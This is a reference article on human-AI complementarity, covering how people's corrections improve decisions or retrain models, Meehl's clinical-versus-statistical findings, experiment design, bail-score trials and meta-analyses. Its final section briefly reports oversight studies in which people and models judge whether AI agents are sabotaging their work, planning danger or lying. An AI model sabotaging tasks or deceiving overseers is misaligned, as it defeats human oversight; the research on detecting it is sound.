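# Human-AI complementarity: when a person's corrections improve the model itself, and when they improve only the decision

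## Two things a correction can improve

Human-AI complementarity is the condition in which a person and an AI model together make better decisions than either makes alone. Researchers in medicine, forecasting, robotics and human-computer interaction usually study it in settings where the model proposes an output and a person accepts or changes it. Such a change, called a correction, can improve the decision at hand without improving the model. If engineers keep the correction and later train the model on it, it can also improve the model, so that later proposals need less fixing.

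In the warehouses of Alibaba Group, a Chinese online retailer, an algorithm prescribes which items go in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, observed that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the packer had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the packer disliked the prescribed arrangement or could not carry it out exactly. Sun and colleagues then used machine learning to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and built a new algorithm that changes its instructions for those packages in advance. A packer with better information improved only the package being packed. It is harder to say how much the algorithm improved, because the predictions are about what packers do, and their changes made packing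 slower overall.

A packer's change is an override, a correction that replaces a recommended decision. A robot acts on a policy, a rule (usually learned) that maps what a system observes to what it does. When a person takes over while the robot is running, the correction is called an intervention.

### Five quantities

Anyone with an imperfect model and a person to correct it can measure the performance of five things: the person alone, the model alone, the two together, the retrained model alone, and the retrained model with the person. All five measurements need outcome labels, which are records of the correct answers that do not come from the person's corrections. If the corrections were used as labels, every correction would count as right by definition.

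*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first three quantities with an invented task of 25 cases. The last two rows below extend that example with two more invented numbers, for 25 new cases of the same difficulty.

| Who decides | Errors in 25 cases |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 15 |
| Model alone | 13 |
| Person with the model | 9 |
| Retrained model alone | 11 |
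| Person with the retrained model | 9 |

**Complementarity** holds when the person and the model together do better than either does alone. Here the model is the better of the two, with 13 errors, and the pair makes 9, which is 4 fewer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this human-AI synergy.

**Augmentation** is a weaker standard, which requires only that the person do better with the model than without it. In the table, the person makes 15 errors alone and 9 with the model. If the pair had made 14 errors, that would still count as augmentation, even though the model alone would have made fewer. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is sensible to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Elsewhere, people who praise human-AI teams mostly have the stricter standard in mind. Amin, Bennouna and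 colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call it impairment when a person decides worse with the model's advice than without it, which in this example would mean 16 or more errors.

The totals don't show how the errors overlap. In Hemmer and colleagues' example, the person and the model both get five cases wrong. In another 8 cases (32%), only the person is right, and in 10 (40%), only the model is. The 8 are the opportunity in letting the person overrule the model, and the 10 are the risk. A person who always overruled the model would fix 8 of its errors but add 10 new ones, making the same 15 errors as a person working alone. A router, a rule that decides case by case whether to use the person's answer or the model's, would leave only 5 errors if it always chose correctly, compared with 9 for the pair in the table.

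Complementarity is a fairly weak standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that it is relative, so a poor model and an unskilled person can meet it by making fewer errors together than either would alone, even if they still make many (9 errors in 25 is more than a third). Nobody can observe it until the outcomes are known. The definition also does not cover how much time and attention the gain took, or whether the gain will last after the model is updated. The final two rows of the table bear on this second question.

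**Substitution** means that one party's contribution can replace the other's, so the person adds less as the model improves. The person removed 4 errors from the original model's total but removes only 2 from the retrained model's. The retrained model makes 2 fewer errors on its own, but the person also removes 2 fewer, so the final decisions are only as good as they were before. If the person and the retrained model had made 7 errors together, the person would still remove 4, and there would be no substitution.

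The idea has a precise form in the theory of information. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, take a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements: each says only a little about rain, but the two lying close together says a great deal. Amin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a person and a model. They write $v(S)$ for the value of a piece of information $S$, the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get by using it optimally. If $H$ is what the person knows and $A$ is the model's output, then the most the person can add to the model is

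$$v(H \mid A) = v(H, A) - v(A).$$

The two are substitutes when this is smaller than $v(H)$, the value of the person's knowledge by itself, and complements when it is larger.

Being "complements" in this sense is a much stronger condition than "complementarity". Suppose the barometer alone would prevent 10 of the commuter's bad umbrella decisions a year, the clouds alone 8, and both together 13. Once the commuter has the barometer, the clouds prevent only 3 more, so the two are substitutes. They still show complementarity, because together they beat either one alone. A person whose knowledge overlaps heavily with a model's can therefore achieve complementarity today but add less and less as the model improves.

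**Transfer** is how much training on a person's corrections improves the model's performance when it works alone. In the table, the model's errors fall from 13 to 11, a transfer of 2 errors.

**Retained share** compares that improvement with what the person gave the original model:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{model alone} - \text{retrained model alone}}{\text{model alone} - \text{person with the model}} = \frac{13 - 11}{13 - 9} = 0.5$$

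with every term counted in errors. Retained share is this reference's own measure, and readers will not find it under that name in the literature. A value of 0 means that the model alone is no better after training. At 1 it does as well alone as it used to do with the person. The value can go above 1 if training averages out the person's slips, and below 0 if training makes the model worse. It has no useful meaning when the person did not improve the original model in the first place, and it is jumpy when the person improved it only a little: in this example a single error more or less by the retrained model moves the result by 25 percentage points.

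### What training on corrections means

In the simplest version, engineers store the model's input together with the person's corrected output. They treat the corrected output as the right answer, or target, for that input, and training adjusts the model until its own output comes closer to the target.

A correction can also be used as a pair, with one output preferred over another. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose treating a clinician's override of a medical AI as a preference for the action taken over the one recommended for that patient. Developers already train language models on preferences of this kind through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers. With or without pairs, the training data include an input and a preferred output, but usually not the person's reason for the change.

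A correction can greatly improve a decision while making the model slightly worse. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined an actuarial table on which a certain Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, and a person who knows this correctly lowers the forecast to nearly zero. If the table has no column for broken legs, adding the correction to its data only records one more Friday on which Glotz stayed home. With 90 visits in 100 Fridays already on file, the forecast drops to 90 in 101, or 89.1%. That is slightly too low for Fridays when Glotz is healthy, and still far too high for the next Friday when he has a broken leg.

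Missing inputs are only one way for this to happen. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient with heart failure for whom the guidelines and the AI both recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override the recommendation and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they doubt their own skill in starting the drug. The referral may well be prudent. But a model that learns naively from the 35 overrides will stop recommending the drug, although the advice was correct and the clinicians needed support in following it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They offer a framework and have not yet reported tests of its predictions, but the result in this example follows from the training data, because a model fitted mostly to referrals will recommend referral.

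### Where a person's gain can come from

A gain may come from information the model lacks, better use of information that both the person and the model have, or luck. Whether the gain can transfer depends on its source.

Private information is anything relevant to the outcome that the person observes but the model's inputs do not contain. A model that reads X-rays uses only the pixels, while a radiologist may also have talked to the patient or read the medical history. Hemmer and colleagues call this difference information asymmetry. More training on the same inputs cannot supply the missing information. If a clinician overrides a recommendation because the patient mentions having stopped a medication, and the chart has no note of it, Singh and colleagues would have the engineers expand what the system records about patients, and would not count the override as evidence against the recommendation.

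A person may also make better use of the same facts. Singh and colleagues describe an experienced internist who rejects the heart drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6, which the system also knew from its inputs. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) consider the models that engineers could feasibly build for a task. They say an expert may be using a decision rule that none of those models can express, may have information missing from the inputs, or both. A better rule is the most promising thing to transfer to a model. Enough corrections can teach it, provided the model is flexible enough to represent it.

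Corrections can improve a set of decisions by luck alone. If a model is right half the time on a set of hard yes-or-no cases, and someone picks ten of its answers at random and reverses them, the number of correct answers stays the same on average. But about 17% of the time, at least seven of the ten reversals will be right, for a net gain of four or more correct answers, which is as large as the gain in the table above. A model can't learn anything from such a gain, and it probably won't recur on the next batch of cases.

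Real corrections mix all of these, along with changes made because time was short or a clinic's protocol required them. As Singh and colleagues concede, clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so anyone who wants to know the source of an override must infer it from patterns in the data, partly with statistical tests for private information.

### Meehl's finding and the question it left

Doubts about what experts add are older than AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl asked whether a trained clinician or a simple formula better predicts what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole or whether a patient will respond to a treatment. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) stresses that Meehl restricted the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and required the clinician and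 the formula to work from the same data.

The earliest study Meehl found came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 compared a formula with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. Burgess scored 21 factors as 0 or 1 and added them up. Among men the formula classed as unlikely to violate parole, it was right 86% of the time, and the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time. Among those classed as likely to violate, the formula was right 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the formula had to predict for everyone. Later studies had similar results. Recht reports a review from 2000 of 136 such comparisons, in which the formula was clearly better in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%.

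Recht thinks this result nearly follows from how the comparison is set up. If the score is an average over many cases, the best prediction for people with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. A formula can estimate that rate from past cases, and a clinician with the same data can at best match the formula.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features they had coded did.

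Dawes also reviewed an early form of training on human judgment, called bootstrapping. Researchers fitted a linear formula to an expert's judgments, without using outcomes, and then used the formula in place of the expert. When graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, the formula fitted to each judge's predictions was more accurate than the judge. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps the consistent part of a person's judgment and drops the variation from one case to the next. So a model can surpass the people it learns from, at least when its inputs contain the relevant information.

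Meehl's condition that the person and the formula have equal data excludes private information, which people often have outside such studies. But they may not use it well. A 1966 review extended the comparison to clinicians who had interviews that the formula lacked, and still found no advantage for the clinicians. Later researchers shifted from asking which side predicts better to asking what each contributes. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* proposed that relative accuracy depends on how much contextual information exists and whether the person and the model share it equally. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* presented a way to isolate the part of managers' forecasts that a simple model did not supply, and found that model and manager combined beat either alone in all five business settings it examined.

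Alur and colleagues ask why experts still make most high-stakes predictions seventy years after Meehl. An emergency room doctor can examine a bleeding patient, while the standard risk score for such patients uses nine inputs. They argue that a hospital deciding whether to automate needs to know whether a doctor's judgment can improve the best algorithm it could deploy, and that it often matters little whether doctors beat a particular score on average.

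## Designing an experiment that separates complementarity from substitution

Meehl's comparisons measured the person and the formula separately. A test of complementarity must also measure them together, and a test of substitution must change the model and check whether the person's contribution shrinks. Small choices in the setup can produce a false positive for either one.

### The three arms

The basic experiment has three arms, or conditions: the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model's advice. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, follow Hemmer and colleagues in defining the complementarity effect as

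$$CE = \bar y_{H+AI} - \max(\bar y_H,\; y_{AI}),$$

where $\bar y_{H+AI}$ is the average score of people working with the AI, $\bar y_H$ is the average score of people alone, and $y_{AI}$ is the AI's score alone. Complementarity means that $CE$ is above zero.

An experiment without a model-alone arm can show only augmentation. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalyzed seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis (simulated in some studies), and then gave a final answer. Clinicians with the AI were more accurate than clinicians alone in all seven studies, but more accurate than the AI alone in only three. In a study of ECG readings, access to the AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 59% to 66%, but the AI alone scored 70%.

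In 173 of the 840 ECG readings, the AI was right and the clinician's first answer was wrong. The clinicians switched to the right answer in 71 of these and kept the wrong one in 102. In another 83 readings, only the clinician was right at first, and the clinician kept the right answer in 71. Rejecting the AI's answer therefore gained 71 correct readings and lost 102, which left the clinician and AI together about 30 correct readings behind the AI alone.

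Leaving out the person-alone arm causes the opposite problem. A skilled person might do worse with a weak model's advice than without it, yet still easily beat the model. If the experiment compared the pair only with the model, this would look like a success.

### Equal cases, and equal information where possible

All arms should use the same cases, or random samples from the same pool. Otherwise, easier cases in the joint arm could look like complementarity. The choice of pool also limits how far the result generalizes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), three ways of combining people and AI each beat either one alone, but the comparison used 122 items from a low-confidence subset, on which people and AI were about equally accurate. Those conditions favor complementarity, so the result may not hold on items where confidence is high.

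Equal information is harder to arrange, but it rules out private information as the source of a gain.

Two court experiments differ in what information the judges had. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a risk score that some US judges receive when deciding whether an arrested person must pay bail. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge could also learn things from a police affidavit and a defense attorney that the score did not include. Judges in a Utah trial decided from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that the researchers could therefore observe everything the judges observed. An experimenter who controls the files could also run the joint arm twice, with and without the material that the score omits, to measure how much that material improves the joint decisions.

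### Who sees the advice

The experiment should randomize when a person sees the model's advice. If people choose for themselves, they will probably consult the model on hard cases, and its advice will then seem to cause errors that are due to the difficulty of those cases.

The experimenter can randomize cases or people. Randomizing cases requires fewer people, because each person supplies data for both conditions. In a Dane County trial that used this design, the judge received the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that people like to decide consistently. A judge who gets the score in only half the cases may ignore it in all of them, in which case the trial would underestimate the effect of supplying it every time. They also model judges who respond less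 after many high-risk warnings, or who lose trust after seeing the score fail. Their evidence consists of mathematical models and a simulation on the Dane County data, which show how the bias could arise but not whether it did. The trial's researchers tested for spillover between cases and found none, but acknowledged that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

Habits can change during an experiment, too. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed such changes. Wang and Baiocchi split the total effect of advice at a given time into two parts. The immediate effect is what advice does for someone who has never had it, and the habituation effect is the further change from having had it all along. For example, clinicians who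 learn to ignore constant alerts might show a good immediate effect but a bad habituation effect.

Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the advice after using it with people who never had it. This effect can bias the person-alone arm in any trial that randomizes cases, because someone who has learned from the model, or has come to rely on it, may no longer decide as a person without a model would. Their proposed design randomizes people instead, so that some always get advice, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. An experimenter who needs only the total effect can drop the staggered groups and recruit fewer people.

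### Answering before or after the advice

In many experiments the person answers, sees the model's answer, and may then revise. The first answer shows what the person would have said about each case without the model, so the experimenter can count good and bad overrides, as in the ECG study. If the person sees the model's answer from the start, the experimenter knows only the final answer and needs a separate group of unaided people for comparison.

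Having people answer before they see the model's advice has drawbacks. They may defend the answer they have already given, and they get a second look at the case, which could help even without advice. A control group that takes a second look with no advice would separate that effect from the effect of the advice. The method also fails in tasks with many linked steps. For example, a shopkeeper who orders too much stock on Monday can't undo the order after seeing the model's suggestion.

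Whether people answer before or after seeing an AI's prediction may matter less than it seems. Fogliato and colleagues had online participants predict whether defendants would be rearrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and those who saw it from the start. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that those who answered first did better relative to what was attainable with the information they had.

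### Fixing the score and the test

The experimenter should choose the scoring rule before seeing results, because afterward it is easy to pick whichever measure favors the pair. The rule also has to reflect how bad different mistakes are. If missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a pair that makes fewer total errors than the model may still be worse. The rule can also account for the person's time. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) subtracts a penalty for involving a person, so someone who improves the decision may still not be worth consulting if the penalty is large enough.

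The statistical test must compare the human-AI pair's score with both the person's solo score and the AI's. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) gives a simple version for a study with eight or nine participants. The researchers subtract each participant's solo score, and separately the AI's fixed score, from that participant's assisted score. They then test whether each average difference is zero by trying every combination of signs for the individual differences. Eight participants give only 256 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008.

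Testing the two differences separately also avoids a downward bias in estimates of $CE$, which arises because the larger of two noisy averages tends to be too high. This bias makes a positive result somewhat more convincing, but it can hide a small gain when the two solo scores are close.

### The inventory experiment

Baek and colleagues ran their experiment in a classroom, with 69 participants who managed the stock of three clothing products in a computer game. In each period a participant chose how much to order, without knowing future demand. The score was profit divided by the revenue from meeting all demand with no stock left over. Demand and delivery delays were identical in every arm.

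A standard inventory formula recommended an order quantity each period. In some arms, a large language model (LLM), Gemini 3 Flash, received that recommendation and produced its own.

| Who decides the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| LLM, seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person, seeing both recommendations | 0.534 |
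| LLM, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

For the complementarity test, Baek and colleagues took the better of the two solo scores for each product and averaged them, which gave 0.4842. People with the LLM scored 0.5338, a gain of 0.0496, or about 10%. To test the gain, they used a bootstrap, redrawing participants at random from the data 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. This gave a one-sided p-value of 0.0001.

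In this test's "human alone" arm, the person saw the formula's recommendation. No arm had a person working without an algorithm. This is a sensible baseline for a company that already uses such a formula, but the experiment measures the effect of adding an LLM to a person and a formula, and doesn't measure how an unaided person would have done.

The bootstrap resampled people but kept the same three products. The tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that other students would show a gain on these products, but much weaker evidence about other products. Participants helped in part by noticing when orders were lost and ordering more. The formula still counted those lost orders as stock on its way, and the LLM sometimes followed the formula.

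An average gain can also appear when no player beats the better of their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose the AI scores 50, a weak player scores 30 alone and a strong player scores 70 alone. The weak player copies the AI and gets 50, while the strong player ignores it and gets 70. Their average with the AI is 60, compared with 50 for the players alone and 50 for the AI alone, so $CE$ is 10.

Baek and colleagues could not check whether each person did better with the LLM than the better of their own play and the AI's, because nobody played the same product both with and without the LLM. They could still calculate the minimum share of people who gained in this sense. If 70% of people would score below some level using the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 30% of people working with the AI score below it, then at least 40% must have gained. This method gave minimums of 61%,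 30% and 36% for the three products. With only about 20 people per group, though, chance alone could often produce a gap of 20 percentage points, so the two lower figures are fairly uncertain. The average individual gain was clearly above zero for only one product.

### Two meanings of "complement"

Baek and colleagues link gains that neither people nor AI could achieve alone to the two being "complements rather than substitutes." But "complements" also has a stricter sense, in which having one thing makes the other more valuable, as with temperature and dew point. In that sense, a person complements a model only if the person's contribution grows as the model improves.

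Let $M(q)$ be the score of a model of quality $q$ alone, $T(q)$ the score of the pair, and $P$ the person's score alone. The two meanings are then

$$T(q) > \max(M(q), P) \qquad\text{and}\qquad T(q) - M(q)\ \text{rises with}\ q.$$

An experiment with a single model can't test the right-hand condition, which concerns how the person's contribution changes from one model to a better one. The left-hand condition concerns only one model.

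The inventory experiment suggests that the left can hold while the right fails. The person added 0.090 to the formula's score (0.466 against 0.376) but only 0.052 to the LLM's (0.534 against 0.482). The pair beat both members, yet the person contributed less to the better system. The drop of 0.038 is only slightly larger than the margin of error implied by the published confidence intervals, so the evidence is only suggestive. The drop fits Baek and colleagues' explanation for the gain, that people and LLMs both improve on the formula by noticing demand shifts, seasons and lost orders, and so can catch some of each other's mistakes.

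When a model improves, the person's contribution shrinks if the model stops making errors the person was already catching, and stays the same if the person had missed those errors too. Similarly, Amin and colleagues point out that a better model does not necessarily help an expert if it improved only at things the expert already knew.

A person's contribution grows only if the new model makes the person more useful, perhaps by showing which of its answers deserve a check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) randomly assigned 110 people to five versions of an AI adviser. People gave better final answers when the adviser's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. The adviser's accuracy was held at 66%, so the whole improvement came from the combination of person and model.

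### Testing whether the person can be replaced

An experimenter can test for substitution by randomly assigning people to better and worse versions of the model, measuring how each version performs alone, and checking whether people's contribution falls as the model's score rises.

*OmniMechanism Design* tests lower-quality AI advice, about 70% and then about 60% accurate. At 60%, when consulting a person carries no penalty, the learned rules make substantial use of human input and beat the AI alone. Lowering accuracy artificially is convenient, but the added errors may be easier to catch than those a real model makes. Testing successive real versions of a model would be a better guide to what will happen with the next release.

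Another design replaces the person with a second model. The second model receives the same cases and the same output from the original model, and can override that output just as the person could. If it improves the decisions as much as the person did, the gain did not require a person. Running the original model again to review its own output is a useful control, since it shows how much of the gain comes simply from a second look.

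The inventory experiment includes part of this design. Given the formula's recommendation, a person scored 0.466 and the LLM scored 0.482, so in that role the LLM was at least as good a replacement. The main experiment had no arm in which a second LLM reviewed the first, however, and some of the person's further gain of 0.052 might have been available that way. (If the corrections will later train the model, the comparison also needs a copy retrained without them.)

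This comparison works only if the second model has the same information as the person. If the model gets only a few numbers from a form while the person also talks to the patient, the model may do poorly because the form leaves out what the patient said.

### When outcomes are visible only for some decisions

In the inventory game, everyone learns what demand was, regardless of how much they ordered. But in many real settings, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the arrested person would have committed a crime if released without bail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes a simple error count misleading, because the cases with known outcomes are the ones the judge considered safe.

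Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a team that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, show that randomizing the advice solves part of this problem. They count a decision as a false negative if the judge releases someone without bail who then commits a crime, and as a false positive if the judge requires bail from someone who would not have committed one. Nobody can observe false positives. But randomization makes the cases with and without the score alike on average, so the share of people who would commit no crime if released is the same in both groups. Everyone in that share is either a false positive ($FP$) or a true negative ($TN$), meaning a person released without bail who commits no crime. Therefore

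$$FP_{\text{score}} + TN_{\text{score}} = FP_{\text{none}} + TN_{\text{none}},$$

and so

$$FP_{\text{score}} - FP_{\text{none}} = TN_{\text{none}} - TN_{\text{score}}.$$

The right-hand side contains only people the judge released, whose outcomes are known. The researchers can tell how much the score changed the number of false positives, but not how many there were.

Slides from an earlier talk by Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) give the counts for the 1,891 cases in the Dane County trial. Without the score, the judge released 705 of 943 people without bail, of whom 211 committed a new crime and 494 did not. With the score, the judge released 705 of 948, of whom 202 committed a new crime and 503 did not. False negatives fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases, and true negatives rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so false positives fell by the same amount. Together, these changes amount to about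 1.7 percentage points fewer errors with the score, but the margin of error on this simple calculation is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose estimates also adjust for differences between cases, likewise found no significant improvement. The judge agreed with the score's recommendation 5.6 points more often after seeing it, so the score had some influence on decisions but did not detectably improve their accuracy.

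The trial had no model-alone arm, because a judge had to make every decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still work out what the score would have recommended in each case. When the judge and the score agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only disagreements affect the comparison. Without seeing the score, the judge released 195 people for whom it would have recommended bail, and their outcomes are known. The judge also required bail from 89 people for whom the score would have recommended release, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. Assuming that all 89 would have committed a crime, and then that none would, gives upper and lower limits for the score's performance.

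Even with these limits, the score alone produced clearly more false positives than the judge. The judge was the better choice whenever a false positive was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At the lower ratios tested, the data didn't show which was better. Llama 3, an older open language model, also produced harsher decisions than the judge when given the score's inputs. The judge had more information than the score or Llama 3, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better judgment from that of private information.

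These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. They also depend on a narrow definition of a correct decision, under which bail is right for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, whether or not bail would prevent the crime. The Utah trial allows another approach to selective labels, which is to compare similar files on which judges decided differently. This comparison is more plausible there because the researchers saw everything the judges saw.

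### Trusting too much, or trusting the wrong advice

When a human-AI pair falls short of what it could achieve, the person may be following the model too often or too rarely, or about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues use decision theory to separate losses due to how often the person follows the model from losses due to which cases they follow it in. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the model, so measuring it requires knowing the person's answer before they see the advice.

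Hemmer and colleagues' 25-case example can illustrate the method if we assume that the person followed the model in 12 of the 18 disagreements. The model was right in 10 of those 18. The pair made 9 errors, and a perfect router would have made 5. Someone who had to follow the model exactly 12 times, but chose the cases perfectly, would have made 7. So of the pair's 4 avoidable errors, 2 come from following the model too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 2 come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the largest possible gain over the better solo option, here 13 − 5 = 8 errors, so each loss is 0.25.

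In real data, even an ideal decision-maker would not always know whether to trust the person or the model. Guo and colleagues therefore define the ideal as the best anyone could do with the information shown. This ideal is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation that fits past cases too closely overstates it. They checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

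Before running a full experiment, it is worth using a pilot to estimate how large the gain could be. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with different kinds of AI help. Guo and colleagues found that the AI in that study was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. Changing how the AI presented its advice therefore could not have produced much complementarity.

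Bansal and colleagues had avoided this by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The pairs did better than either the people or the AI alone, and explaining the AI's answers did not help further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people trust the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed it too often, but they found that most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have recovered only a small part of that loss, and they suggest explanations that help people tell where the AI is likely to be wrong.

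## How much people improve a model's decisions, and which errors they miss

In experiments, people working with an AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this by pooling 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, so that studies with different scoring could be compared. People with an AI scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.64 moves an average performer to about the 74th percentile, and a loss of 0.23 to about the 41st.

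The result depends heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on fake hotel reviews and on pictures of birds, with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the bird pictures, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

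Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the same pattern would appear even if they weren't. If the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated, the AI would be right in 69% of the hotel-review cases that only one of them got right, but in only 39% of such cases for birds. Someone who couldn't tell when the AI was wrong would therefore do worse by sticking to their own answers about hotels, and better by doing so about birds. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined.

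The type of task also mattered. When choosing among fixed options, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When creating something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher, but this gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

These experiments predate current models, and most used AI that does not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) later analyzed only studies of generative AI and found nearly the same pattern. People with an AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The margins of error overlap with the earlier ones, so it isn't clear that the loss has grown. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task,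 although this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways.

The newer analysis covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, but only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, measured the AI alone. The rest can show only augmentation, meaning that people did better with AI than without it. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, and because publication is slow, few of those can have tested the models of late 2026.

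### How much there is to gain

Xu and colleagues measured how much a perfect router could gain, which an average loss doesn't show. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, they gave the same questions separately to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people without special expertise. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of several people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect router would have added about 9 points. The best router that Xu and colleagues built added 0.4 points, or about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish that from no gain.

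The router used confidence to choose between the model's answer and a person's, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about deception, its confidence did not predict whether it was right. The router therefore used the model's answer on at least 93% of questions and rarely identified the ones where people could help.

People and the model tended to miss different things. In one set of conversations, people caught attempts at social manipulation, while the model caught technical threats. In transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their assigned work, people spotted behavior that resembled everyday fraud, and the model was better at finding sabotage inside routine operations. In fact-checking, people did well on questions a single search could answer, and the model did well on those that required several steps.

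*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar division between a person and a team of AI agents that planned and ran measurements. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person found them by looking at plots. The person noticed in one case that the measurements had drifted toward one of two structures in the sample, and in another that the measurement points sat on a 0.05 mm grid although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. The second observation led an agent to find the faulty code. The person caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third, so the agents did most of the checking.

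In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had more success with people who checked facts. According to Xu and colleagues, the team achieved complementarity by routing questions between people and an AI and giving the people suitable help. People relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the search results and evidence it had gathered, but not its verdict.

The largest study of this kind uses tasks from AI oversight, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 online raters. They took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer and compared it with the answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

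| Outcome, people without help and Sonnet | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only the people right (opportunity) | 12.7% |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. A perfect router would have reached 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone. That gain is much larger than in Xu and colleagues' data, mainly because people and the model were about equally accurate here.

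Gains elsewhere may be smaller, for two reasons. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run, and rejected several otherwise suitable monitoring tasks because the model already scored above 95%, leaving people almost nothing to correct. The opportunity also includes people's lucky guesses, which a perfect router would use but no real router could identify in advance.

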